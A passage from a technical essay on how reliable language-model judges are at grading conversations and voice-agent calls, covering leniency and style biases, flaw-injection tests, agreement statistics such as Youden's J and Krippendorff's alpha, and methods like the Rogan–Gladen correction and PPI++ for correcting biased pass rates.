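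These alterations are a better test than the low agreement, which could have many causes. The results suggest that the judges respond more to the content and tone of individual lines than to how the lines fit together. The team's finding about scrambled chats fits this explanation, though neither result gives a false acceptance rate.

Judging search results provides a cleaner test. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models decide whether passages were relevant to a query. When the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, they rated 19% to 45% of passages above the human label and only 2% to 11% below it. Their average confidence in wrong verdicts was above 95%, so a developer couldn't find the errors by looking for low confidence. On a four-point scale, the models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score. They more often rated it slightly or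 moderately relevant, which suggests that they tend to avoid the lowest score.

The researchers then added one sentence to passages that both people and the model had labeled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one added sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of words in a text. Another was the query itself. A third answered the query without using its words, saying that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives.

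Repeating the query was often enough for a perfect score, and Gemma-3-4B gave one to most of the passages altered this way. The sentence that answered the question rarely earned a perfect score. Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B made this mistake much less often. Because only one sentence changed, the experiment shows that matching words cause some false acceptances. The same effect might lead a judge to accept a voice assistant's reply that repeats a user's correction and then ignores it, but Yu and colleagues didn't test conversations.

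Passages were also rewritten with the aim of preserving their meaning. Changing between active and passive voice made little difference to the scores. Shortening a passage lowered its score, and lengthening raised the scores of passages that had started low. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because a shorter passage may have lost useful details. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both wrote the new versions and checked that they kept the original meaning.

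Style can also make judges less likely to choose an answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested how judges chose between a better and a worse answer after one of them received a citation, an emotional tone or extra length. The table shows the median accuracy of the language models from 2026.

| Added feature | Before the change | Added to the worse answer | Added to the better answer |
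|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Extra length | 97% | 98% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were both more accurate when these stylistic features were added to the worse answer, and less accurate when they were added to the better one. The features therefore made both judges harsher toward the answer that contained them. Older findings that judges reward length may not apply to recent models.

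Style seems to matter most when the judge detects no difference in substance. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Hinglish and Bengali, with right and wrong answers in both confident and hedged styles. When the judge marked them one at a time, it was 99.8% accurate and treated both styles alike. Given two equally correct answers, one confident and one hedged, it picked the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. A pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging in single answers too, but most of it disappeared after the researchers repaired faulty templates.

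These questions were easy for the judge, so it didn't need to rely on style. Confidence might have had more influence on a question it couldn't answer. The explanations based on style and on a missing standard may therefore both be right, with the judge relying on style when it lacks a better standard.

### Learning to be agreeable

Developers train many chatbots to produce the kinds of response that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. If people dislike criticism, a model could learn to avoid criticizing and carry that habit into judging. This would raise *P*₊ without affecting what the judge can detect or verify.

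It is plausible that training on approval makes judges accept flawed exchanges, but the available evidence only partly bears on this. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues asked models about identical claims, either asking whether a statement was correct or whether the speaker who made it was correct. They found that attributing a claim to a speaker can change the verdict, an effect they call dialogic deference. This doesn't show that training on approval produced the effect, because models could also have learned it from ordinary text, which has different conventions for assessing people and statements.

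NUS's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that models people rate highly weren't reliably better at rejecting invalid feedback on student code. This offers some support for the hypothesis, but the hypothesis also requires that models with more approval training be worse at rejecting such feedback when everything else is equal. Comparing finished models can't establish that, because they also differ in size, data and much else.

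Approval training also can't be the whole explanation, because some judges are too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, is lenient on one task and strict on another, which we wouldn't expect if general agreeableness determined its judgments.

The link between approval training and lenient judging remains a hypothesis. A direct test would have versions of one model from several stages of approval training judge the same exchanges. If the link exists, later versions should reject fewer of the flawed exchanges (a lower TNR) and accept at least as many of the good ones (a level or higher TPR), even for flaws that every version can describe correctly when asked.

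### Which remedies should work

If the judge doesn't detect a timing flaw, developers can give it a transcript with start and end times, put each speaker on a separate audio channel, or use a model trained on timing. These changes should raise the TNR for timing flaws even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. Telling a judge with a plain transcript to be stricter would only make it reject more good exchanges along with the bad ones.

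If the judge excuses flaws, developers should ask for a separate verdict on each criterion and fail the exchange if any verdict is negative. Averaging the verdicts would let positive ones outweigh a negative one. The prompt should also set thresholds, such as how long an overlap can last, because a judge that scores timing separately can still rate an interruption as natural.

When the judge lacks a standard, the remedy depends on the task. A reference answer works when only one answer is right, but an incomplete one can make the judge too strict instead of too lenient. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with reference answers made 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones on 624 answers, and most of the strict errors occurred because the references left out acceptable answers. For conversations, the judge should receive whatever the assistant had to respect,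 such as the user's stated wishes, the documents it consulted and its operating instructions. Kumar and colleagues found that the source accounted for all of the improvement in detecting errors, while stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge detected errors at 98% of the rate it achieved with the full source, which suggests that a long conversation could be reduced to the few turns that matter, if developers can identify them.

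If style misleads the judge, rewriting responses in a uniform style before judging should help more than a warning. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) tested a warning against rewarding long answers, and agreement with human marks fell from 92% to 89% because the judge began to treat length as evidence of correctness. The test had only 93 answers, so the drop is about three verdicts, but the result gives no reason to expect a warning to help. In spoken conversation, uniform rewriting could remove hesitation and tone, which the judge may need to assess.

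If approval training causes the leniency, better input and references should not eliminate it entirely, and developers would need a judge with different training. They could also leave out the speaker and ask only whether a statement is correct. This is easy for a factual claim, but a judge can't assess an interruption without knowing who interrupted whom.

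## How to test a judge

A typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student code had a true positive rate (TPR) of about 96% and a true negative rate (TNR) of about 25%. If 75 of 1,000 exchanges are flawed, a judge with these rates is right 90.7% of the time, while a program that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time.

Three other statistics give the program no credit for this:

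Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Youden's *J* = TPR + TNR − 1

Cohen's kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the formula for kappa, *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if the judge made the same number of acceptances and rejections at random. This judge accepts 94.4% of the exchanges (888 sound ones and 56 flawed ones), and 92.5% of the exchanges are sound, so *p*ₑ = 0.944 × 0.925 + 0.056 × 0.075 = 0.877. Kappa is therefore (0.907 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), about 0.24.

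The table adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a TPR of 83.8% and a TNR of 53.5% in the same study.

| | Accept everything | TPR 96%, TNR 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 60.5% | 68.7% |
| Youden's *J* | 0 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Gemini scores higher on balanced accuracy and *J*, but the more lenient judge scores slightly higher on kappa, because kappa depends on how common flaws are. If half the exchanges were flawed, kappa would equal *J*, giving Gemini 0.37 and the other judge 0.21. Two teams testing the same two judges could therefore disagree about which is better if their test sets had different proportions of flawed exchanges.

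In Thakur and colleagues' guessing model, *J* equals *P*c, the probability that the judge identifies the right verdict without guessing, because adding the two rates cancels the guessing terms. But *J* doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept or reject responses. A very strict judge with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 96% would also have a *J* of 0.21, so a test report needs both rates.

The number of flawed exchanges in a test limits how precisely it can measure the TNR. With 75 flawed exchanges, a TNR of 25% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many sound exchanges the test includes.

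### When nearly every rating is high

A judge that gives ratings instead of verdicts can also seem accurate if nearly all the human ratings are high. Salesforce uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate calls handled by a customer support voice agent. In July 2026 its researchers compared Gemini's ratings with those of three people, in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*.

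The researchers used 209 stereo recordings, with the agent on one channel and the caller on the other. In 152 of these, the agent spoke with callers who had various accents, some of whom whispered, talked in fragments or kept interrupting. The researchers had deliberately damaged the other 57. The three raters scored five practice calls and discussed their disagreements. They then rated every recording from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which ones were damaged or how Gemini had scored them. Gemini scored the audio directly, using the same rubrics.

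None of the eight qualities covers whether the agent spoke at the right moment. Even "interruption audio quality" is about clicks and distortion when voices overlap.

The table shows how often Gemini came within one point of the three raters' average. The third column, calculated from the published distribution of those averages, shows how often a program that always answered 5 would do the same.

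| Quality | Gemini within 1 point | Always answering 5 | Rank correlation, Gemini and people | Rank correlation among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent and dialect handling | 92.3% | 97.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Speech clarity | 90.9% | 88.5% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Audio clarity | 89.0% | 87.1% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Natural prosody | 67.5% | 59.8% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Pronunciation of names, numbers etc. | 66.5% | 91.4% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
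| Interruption audio quality | 60.3% | 26.8% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Adapting to the caller's pace | 48.8% | 66.5% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Overall fidelity | 43.5% | 84.2% | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The program that always answers 5 beats Gemini on four of the eight qualities. On speech clarity, Gemini scores 90.9%, which is only five recordings better than the program. The comparison is unfair to Gemini on overall fidelity, because its prompt allowed only three ratings there, which the researchers converted to 1, 3 and 5. If the human average was 4.4, neither 3 nor 5 matched it exactly, and a 3 counted as a miss.

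People's ratings of speech clarity agreed less than chance would predict. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between people rating the same recording and *D*ₑ is the disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. For speech clarity it was −0.15.

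This can happen if, for example, one rater gives every call a 4 and the other two give every call a 5. The three are always within a point of each other, but two of the three pairs disagree on every call, so *D*ₒ is 2/3. A third of all ratings are 4s and two thirds are 5s, so two ratings drawn at random differ only 4/9 of the time. Alpha is 1 − (2/3) / (4/9) = −0.5. The ratings are so close together that one slightly stricter rater makes ratings of the same call differ more often than ratings drawn at random. Each rater also gives every call the same score, so the ratings contain no information about which calls were clearer.

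The Salesforce ratings had a similar pattern. The three raters averaged 3.74, 4.71 and 4.85 on speech clarity, and 185 of the 209 recordings had an average of at least 4. The low alpha reflects both the shape of this distribution and real disagreement, although the researchers attribute it only to the distribution. All three raters were within one point of each other on just 50.7% of the recordings, so they often differed by two points or more. Their rank correlation, which ignores differences in strictness, was also close to zero. The 90.9% figure compares Gemini with the raters' average, which hides disagreement among them.

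### Could the judge be a fourth rater?

The Salesforce researchers argue that Gemini could replace a human rater or serve as a fourth one on the qualities where it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They count five of the eight qualities as meeting this standard because the two rank correlations in the table differ by at most 0.07, a threshold they chose after seeing the data.

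This standard is reasonable when people agree well, but here the correlation among people on those five qualities was between 0.01 and 0.17. Random ratings of speech clarity would have a correlation of about zero and would also pass, even though adding a random fourth rater to three people who can't agree would make the average worse.

A better judge can also do worse by this standard. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, it met the threshold on four qualities instead of five. It failed on the other four, three of them because it agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. On interruption audio quality, for instance, its correlation with people was 0.40, compared with 0.25 among people.

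People agreed fairly well only on audio clarity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them only about half as well as they agreed with each other. That agreement came mainly from the damaged recordings. On the other 152 calls, the correlation among people fell from 0.47 to 0.07, and Gemini's correlation with them fell to 0.04. The researchers argue that Gemini is a defensible fourth rater for such calls, since nearly all real ones get high ratings. However, a test on calls that barely differ can't distinguish a good judge from one whose ratings don't depend on the audio.

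The practical case for Gemini is stronger. The researchers estimate that three people need about 35 hours to rate 100 five-minute calls, while Gemini can do it for a few dollars. They also argue that software doesn't get tired or change its standards. But they infer this from how software works and didn't test it by scoring the same calls repeatedly, and they ran Gemini at a setting that allows its answers to vary.

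The study gives Salesforce some reason to use Gemini to screen large numbers of calls for obvious problems such as heavy noise. It doesn't show that Gemini can replace people in deciding which ordinary calls were good. Showing that would require a test set with many more bad calls and rubrics clear enough for people to agree on the ratings. The researchers recommend leaving overall fidelity and adaptation to the caller's pace out of headline results until they have rewritten the rubrics for both.

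### Planting flaws in recordings

When real flaws are rare, researchers can create them. In *flaw injection*, they add a specific flaw at a known point in a good recording or transcript, then check whether the judge scores the altered version lower than the original.

The Salesforce researchers damaged ten high-quality recordings in six ways and analysed the eight that all three human raters had scored in full. They counted a flaw as detected if the judge's score, or the human raters' average, fell by at least one point. The table shows the results for audio clarity.

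| Damage | Detected by people | Detected by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, which cuts off the loudest peaks of the sound | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Heavy background noise | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Conversion to a low sampling rate and back | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| A silence of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Removal of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds of speech | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| A vowel replaced with a different one | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

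Gemini never lowered its clarity score for the eight clipped recordings, but it lowered its prosody and overall fidelity scores for four of them, while people lowered neither. Gemini apparently responded to the distortion but scored it as unnatural speech instead of poor sound. A developer who looked only at audio clarity would conclude that Gemini couldn't detect clipping.

One of the study's proposed safeguards is to have people check any call that Gemini gives less than 4 for audio clarity. This might miss clipped calls, because clipping didn't lower that score. It would be better to follow the study's other suggestion and have a simple program detect clipping from the sound wave and send those calls to a person.

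With only eight recordings, even zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 37%. The study made 48 comparisons, one for each combination of six kinds of damage and eight qualities, and an initial analysis found a significant difference between Gemini and people in seven. That analysis treated the two sets of scores as independent, although they came from the same recordings. The researchers then applied McNemar's test, which considers only the recordings where one side detected the flaw and the other didn't. If both sides were equally good, these recordings should split about evenly. A split of 5 to 0 would have a probability of 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance, while 8 to 0 would have a probability of 0.8%.

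Only two differences passed, and people did better in both. The first was for clipping and audio clarity. The second was for noise and pronunciation, where people lowered their scores for all eight recordings and Gemini lowered its scores for none. The researchers report that Gemini was at least as sensitive as people in 45 of the 48 comparisons, but acknowledge that most of the comparisons were too small to show a difference.

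Some of the planted flaws may also have been too minor to count. People almost never lowered any score for a short silence, a missing fraction of a second or a changed vowel. Gemini lowered its score for interruption audio quality in five of the eight recordings with missing speech, and the initial analysis counted this as greater sensitivity. The lower scores could equally be false alarms or ordinary variation between two runs of the same judge. Scoring each undamaged recording twice would have shown how often the score falls by a point when nothing has changed.

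### Changing the model

Companies often replace one judge model with a newer one and assume earlier test results still apply. To test this assumption, the Salesforce researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all 209 recordings with the same prompts.

The judge's rank correlation with people on audio clarity was 0.20, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.25. But its average score was 2.81, which is 1.52 points below the human average of 4.33. It came within a point of the human average on only 34.9% of recordings, down from 89.0%. It also scored adaptation to the caller's pace 1.44 points too low.

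A rank correlation can't reveal this kind of change, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order the same. A developer who uses the judge only to compare two versions of a voice agent might not notice the change, but one who passes every call with a clarity score of 4 or more would find that many clear calls fail.

### One flaw in one turn

Agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a judge will catch planted flaws in the content of a conversation either. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) compared several automated judges on everyday conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had similar rank correlations with human ratings of relevance, at 0.58 and 0.63. The researchers then planted bad replies, including some that repeated the previous speaker's line. GPT-3.5 rated these repetitions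 above the genuine reply in 48% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4o.

These flaws were crude. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *INSTRUCT-FD*, created subtler ones in *RankJudge*. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair contains a single flaw in a single turn. In the other, the assistant handles a similar situation well. For example, both users might ask something that the document doesn't answer. One assistant invents an answer, while the other says that the information isn't there.

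There are seven types of flaw:

- contradicting an earlier statement
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganised reply
- making up an answer
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing to answer when the document contains the answer

The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A judge that guessed would pick the better conversation half the time, but in a conversation of five turns it would get all three right only once in 70 tries. Requiring all three also exposes judges that pick the right conversation for the wrong reason.

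GPT-5.5 then checked that each flaw was present and that the rest of both conversations was sound. This left 821 of the original 1,200 pairs. Disorganisation was the hardest flaw to plant. GPT-5.5 found no flaw when the reordering was too mild, and reordering that was too strong distorted the facts, which created a different flaw. Only 30 of the 174 pairs meant to have this flaw reached the final set.

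Tang and colleagues used the results to give each of 21 judges a rating and each pair a difficulty, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. The probability that a judge gets all three parts right is

1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − rating) / 400)).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b the lowest, 762. A typical made-up answer had a difficulty of 849, and a typical failure to ask for clarification had a difficulty of 1525. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1510, a 98% chance of fully diagnosing the made-up answer and a 48% chance of fully diagnosing the failure to ask. Weaker judges tended to call every kind of flaw "evasion".

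A model has an advantage on a test it wrote. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. A developer shouldn't test a judge on conversations it wrote.

The results on the final 652 pairs can't be read as rates of missed flaws because of how the researchers selected the pairs. They dropped 118 pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, and then the hardest 5% of the rest. Some of these probably had bad labels, since the researchers had found problems in 17 of the 120 pairs they checked by hand, mostly among the hardest. Dropping pairs that every judge gets wrong is sensible for ranking judges, but a developer worried about acceptance bias would want to find the flaws that all of them miss.

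The test is also pairwise, and its results carry over only partly to pointwise judging. When the researchers had the judges score conversations separately from 1 to 10, the resulting ranking of judges had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the pairwise ranking.

### Broken reasoning and correction for chance

A judge may accept an answer with absurd reasoning because its conclusion is right. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *fallacy oversight*. It is one of twelve biases in the paper's test suite, CALM, which changes one feature of an answer or prompt and checks how the verdict changes.

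Their main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. They also send the original prompt twice to get a consistency rate. On fallacy oversight, the six 2024 models they tested scored between 0.917 and 0.985, where 1 is best. They reported both rates but didn't use one to correct the other.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) adds this correction and applies the test to newer models. Each of 500 questions has two correct answers, one clearer than the other. The test replaces the reasoning in the clearer answer with nonsense but keeps its conclusion. A judge that preferred the clearer answer before the change should now switch to the other, so an unchanged verdict is a mistake in this test.

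But a judge may also change its mind by chance. Let *b* be the share of flaws that the judge ignores and *r* the share of verdicts that change when it sees the same prompt again. A verdict stays the same if the judge ignores the flaw and chance has no effect, or if the judge reacts and chance reverses its decision. If the two are independent, the robustness rate is

RR = *b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*r*.

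Subtracting *r* leaves *b*(1 − 2*r*), which is close to *b* for a consistent judge. Since *r* is 1 minus the consistency rate (CR), the corrected score is

RR − (1 − CR) = RR + CR − 1.

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its verdict in 38% of cases and had a consistency rate of 97%, so its corrected score is 0.38 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.35, or 35 overlooked flaws per 100. GPT-4o overlooked 1 per 100. Among models from 2026, the number was 2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 4 for Qwen3.8-27B, 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

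The corrected score can be misleading for an inconsistent judge. A judge that tossed a coin would have a robustness rate and a consistency rate of 50%, so its corrected score would be zero, the same as for a judge that overlooked nothing. All the language models here were at least 97% consistent on these questions, so this doesn't affect them much.

The other problem does. A judge that preferred the less clear answer in the original pair should still prefer it when the other answer becomes nonsense, but the formula counts the unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the clearer answer in only about 94% of the original pairs, so up to 6 of its 7 overlooked flaws may be correct verdicts. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, up to 4 of 10 may be. Counting only the pairs where the judge originally chose the answer that the test breaks would solve this.

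The test is also very easy. In one example, the task is to find the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine. The broken answer mentions "quantum shopping", unicorn horns and a dragon's scale before concluding, correctly, that the pen costs $1. A judge that rejects this answer might still accept a reply with one plausible mistake. It might even reject the answer for its bizarre style without following the reasoning, since the same study found that judges often disfavor an otherwise good answer when its tone is emotional. Asking the judge to name the flaw, as in *RankJudge*, would help show whether it rejected the answer for its reasoning or its style.

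The study also fixed a weakness in the published CALM data, where the better answer always comes first. A judge that favored the first answer would look accurate. The new version puts the better answer first in only half the pairs. It also adds features such as citations to the better answer as well as the worse one. If only the worse answer had them, a judge biased against citations would look robust.

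### A minimum test

A developer who wants to use a judge to accept or reject conversations should do at least the following:

1. Write down what counts as a flaw, including limits such as the longest acceptable silence, and give people and the judge the same rules.
2. Choose real exchanges without looking at the judge's scores, and have at least two people label each one separately. If they often disagree, improve the rules before testing the judge. Their agreement also provides a benchmark, like the 84.2% among raters in the Voice Arena calls.
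3. Collect at least 100 flawed exchanges and 100 sound ones, which keeps the margin of error for each rate to about 10 percentage points or less. If 7.5% of exchanges are flawed, finding 100 of them means labelling about 1,300.
4. Plant each important type of flaw in sound exchanges, at several levels of severity, and have people confirm that they notice it. Use a different model from the judge to write any new text. Report these results separately, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.
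5. Run the judge exactly as it will run in use, with the same model, prompt, input and passing score. Judge every exchange twice, including the unaltered version of each planted flaw. If the judge compares pairs, show each pair in both orders.
6. Report the TPR and TNR with their margins of error, and give the TNR for each type of flaw. Compare the judge with simple rules, such as accepting everything or always giving the most common score.
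7. Keep the labelled exchanges, which are also needed to correct an estimated pass rate, and repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or input changes. Check the average score and the pass rate as well as the ranking.

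## Correcting a biased judge's scores

A developer who knows a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) can estimate how many exchanges were really acceptable, even if the judge is far too lenient. But this corrects only the average and doesn't show which accepted exchanges were flawed.

### The pass-rate formula

Let θ be the share of exchanges that are really acceptable and *p* the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts sound exchanges at a rate equal to its TPR and flawed ones at a rate of 1 − TNR, so

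*p* = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose 70% of a voice assistant's exchanges are acceptable, and the judge has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, which are typical rates for a judge of feedback on student code. The judge correctly accepts 0.70 × 0.96 = 0.672 of the exchanges and wrongly accepts 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225, so the developer sees a pass rate of 0.897. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.897 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.70.

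Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model judges.

The judge in the example would give a pass rate of 75% to an assistant that got every exchange wrong and 96% to one that got every exchange right. Every system's pass rate falls within those 21 points, so an improvement from 70% to 80% of exchanges correct raises the pass rate by only 2.1 points. The pass rate is too high unless flaws are very rare, in which case it is too low.

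The denominator of the formula is Youden's *J*, here 0.21. Dividing by it undoes the compression, but also multiplies any random error in *p* by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. With 1,000 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points on the raw pass rate and 9 points on the corrected rate, even if the developer knows the TPR and TNR exactly. Labelling 100 exchanges by hand would be just as precise. Reducing the corrected rate's margin to 1.9 points would take about 23 times as many verdicts.

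### How many human labels it takes

In practice the TPR and TNR are estimates too, and their errors add to the uncertainty. If the judge gives *n* verdicts, and people have labelled *m*₀ flawed and *m*₁ sound exchanges to measure the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / *J*².

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this, with slight adjustments for small samples. They tested it in simulations of a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never did.

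More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term, so the number of human labels limits the precision. The judge may even be unnecessary, since people could label a random sample and report its pass rate directly.

*Prediction-powered inference* also combines the two sources. It starts with the human pass rate on a labelled sample, then adds the judge's pass rate on all the exchanges minus its pass rate on that sample. A refined version, PPI++, gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

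The table applies the published formulas to a system with a true pass rate of 70%. It assumes 200 randomly chosen labelled exchanges and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Method | Judge with TPR 96%, TNR 25% | Judge with TPR 90%, TNR 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 19.7 points too high | 4 points too low |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±19 points | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
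| PPI++ | ±6.0 points | ±4.0 points |

For the lenient judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is much worse than using human labels alone, and PPI++ is barely better than using them alone. When the TPR and TNR are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Claude Opus 4.8 would be accurate enough on computer tasks, where its rates were 91.1% and 88.9%. At the 43% success rate in that study, the correction would need about 40% fewer labels than human evaluation alone.

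Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. This is too optimistic as a general guide. The judge in that example has a TNR of 70% and a raw pass rate of 30%, which is the rate expected if none of the answers were acceptable. The interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. If half the answers were acceptable, the same judge and 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

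To use labels efficiently, they suggest starting with ten sound and ten flawed examples, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups according to the judge's errors on those twenty. Their rule assumes that both rates are close to 100%. For the lenient judge above, it gives about twice as many sound examples as flawed ones, whereas the variance formula gives nearly equal numbers.

The correction can be useless when there are very few flawed examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried it on recommendations from several product catalogues. For the film catalogue MovieLens, people had found only three recommendations that weren't in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. With a good judge, the correction may hardly matter. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers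 had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The judge's TPR was 87.1% and its TNR was 96.8%, and the correction didn't change the main conclusions.

The formula fails when a judge accepts everything, because the judge's TPR is then 100% and its TNR is zero, which leaves zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case like this involving an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

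The cause was a design mistake. The check looked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, and ignored the language model judge's quality ratings. All 220 conversations in one set passed, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmations or cart contents, and 113 of those ended up under "brand voice" because the rubric had no suitable category. No formula could recover the defect rate from a check that never failed a conversation for quality, but the developers could connect the check to the judge's notes.

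### When error rates differ between systems

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the share of flawed exchanges changes after people have labelled the examples, as long as the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. A developer could therefore measure these rates once and reuse them for later versions of a voice assistant.

Applying the same correction to every system's scores is safe only if the judge is equally good at judging each system. Its errors then shrink the difference between two systems by a fixed proportion. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 95%, which shrinks every difference to 85% of its true size. Dividing the measured difference by 0.85 recovers the true one.

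Suppose the lenient judge has a TNR of 25% for assistant A but 35% for assistant B, whose flaws are more obvious. B is actually better, with 75% of its exchanges acceptable compared with 70% of A's. The judge accepts 89.7% of A's exchanges and 88.3% of B's. If the developer corrects both scores with the rates measured on A, A gets 70% and B gets 63%. The raw scores wrongly put A ahead by about 1.5 points, and the correction increases that gap to 7 points.

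Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows each judge's *J* for each model's answers.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
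| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, a comparison that assumed the same judge error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Han and colleagues' results suggest that newer judges have the same problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong answers from one system much more often than from the others.

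Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system and checking whether the difference between systems is close to zero. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer shouldn't use the same rates across systems. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that using the same rates is safe, because a large difference can go undetected in a small sample. The check also needs fresh labels for each system, which removes much of the benefit of reusing old ones.

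### Vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues used 14 lenient judges to estimate what share of each system's feedback comments on student code were valid, and tried two ways of improving those estimates. They had human labels for six systems to compare with.

The usual way to combine judges is a majority vote, which accepted a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid. Its estimate for the worst of the six systems was off by 14.8 percentage points. Much of this error came from missing labels, because a judge's failure to return a usable label in effect counted as a vote against the comment. After the researchers repaired many of the labels, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority vote still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

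A *minority veto* instead rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges label it invalid. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, kept the TPR at 95.5% and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing labels did little harm because only "invalid" labels count toward the veto. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so another task might need a different one. If one "invalid" label were enough, the veto would still miss the 26% of invalid comments that no judge caught, and could reject up to 42% of the valid ones.

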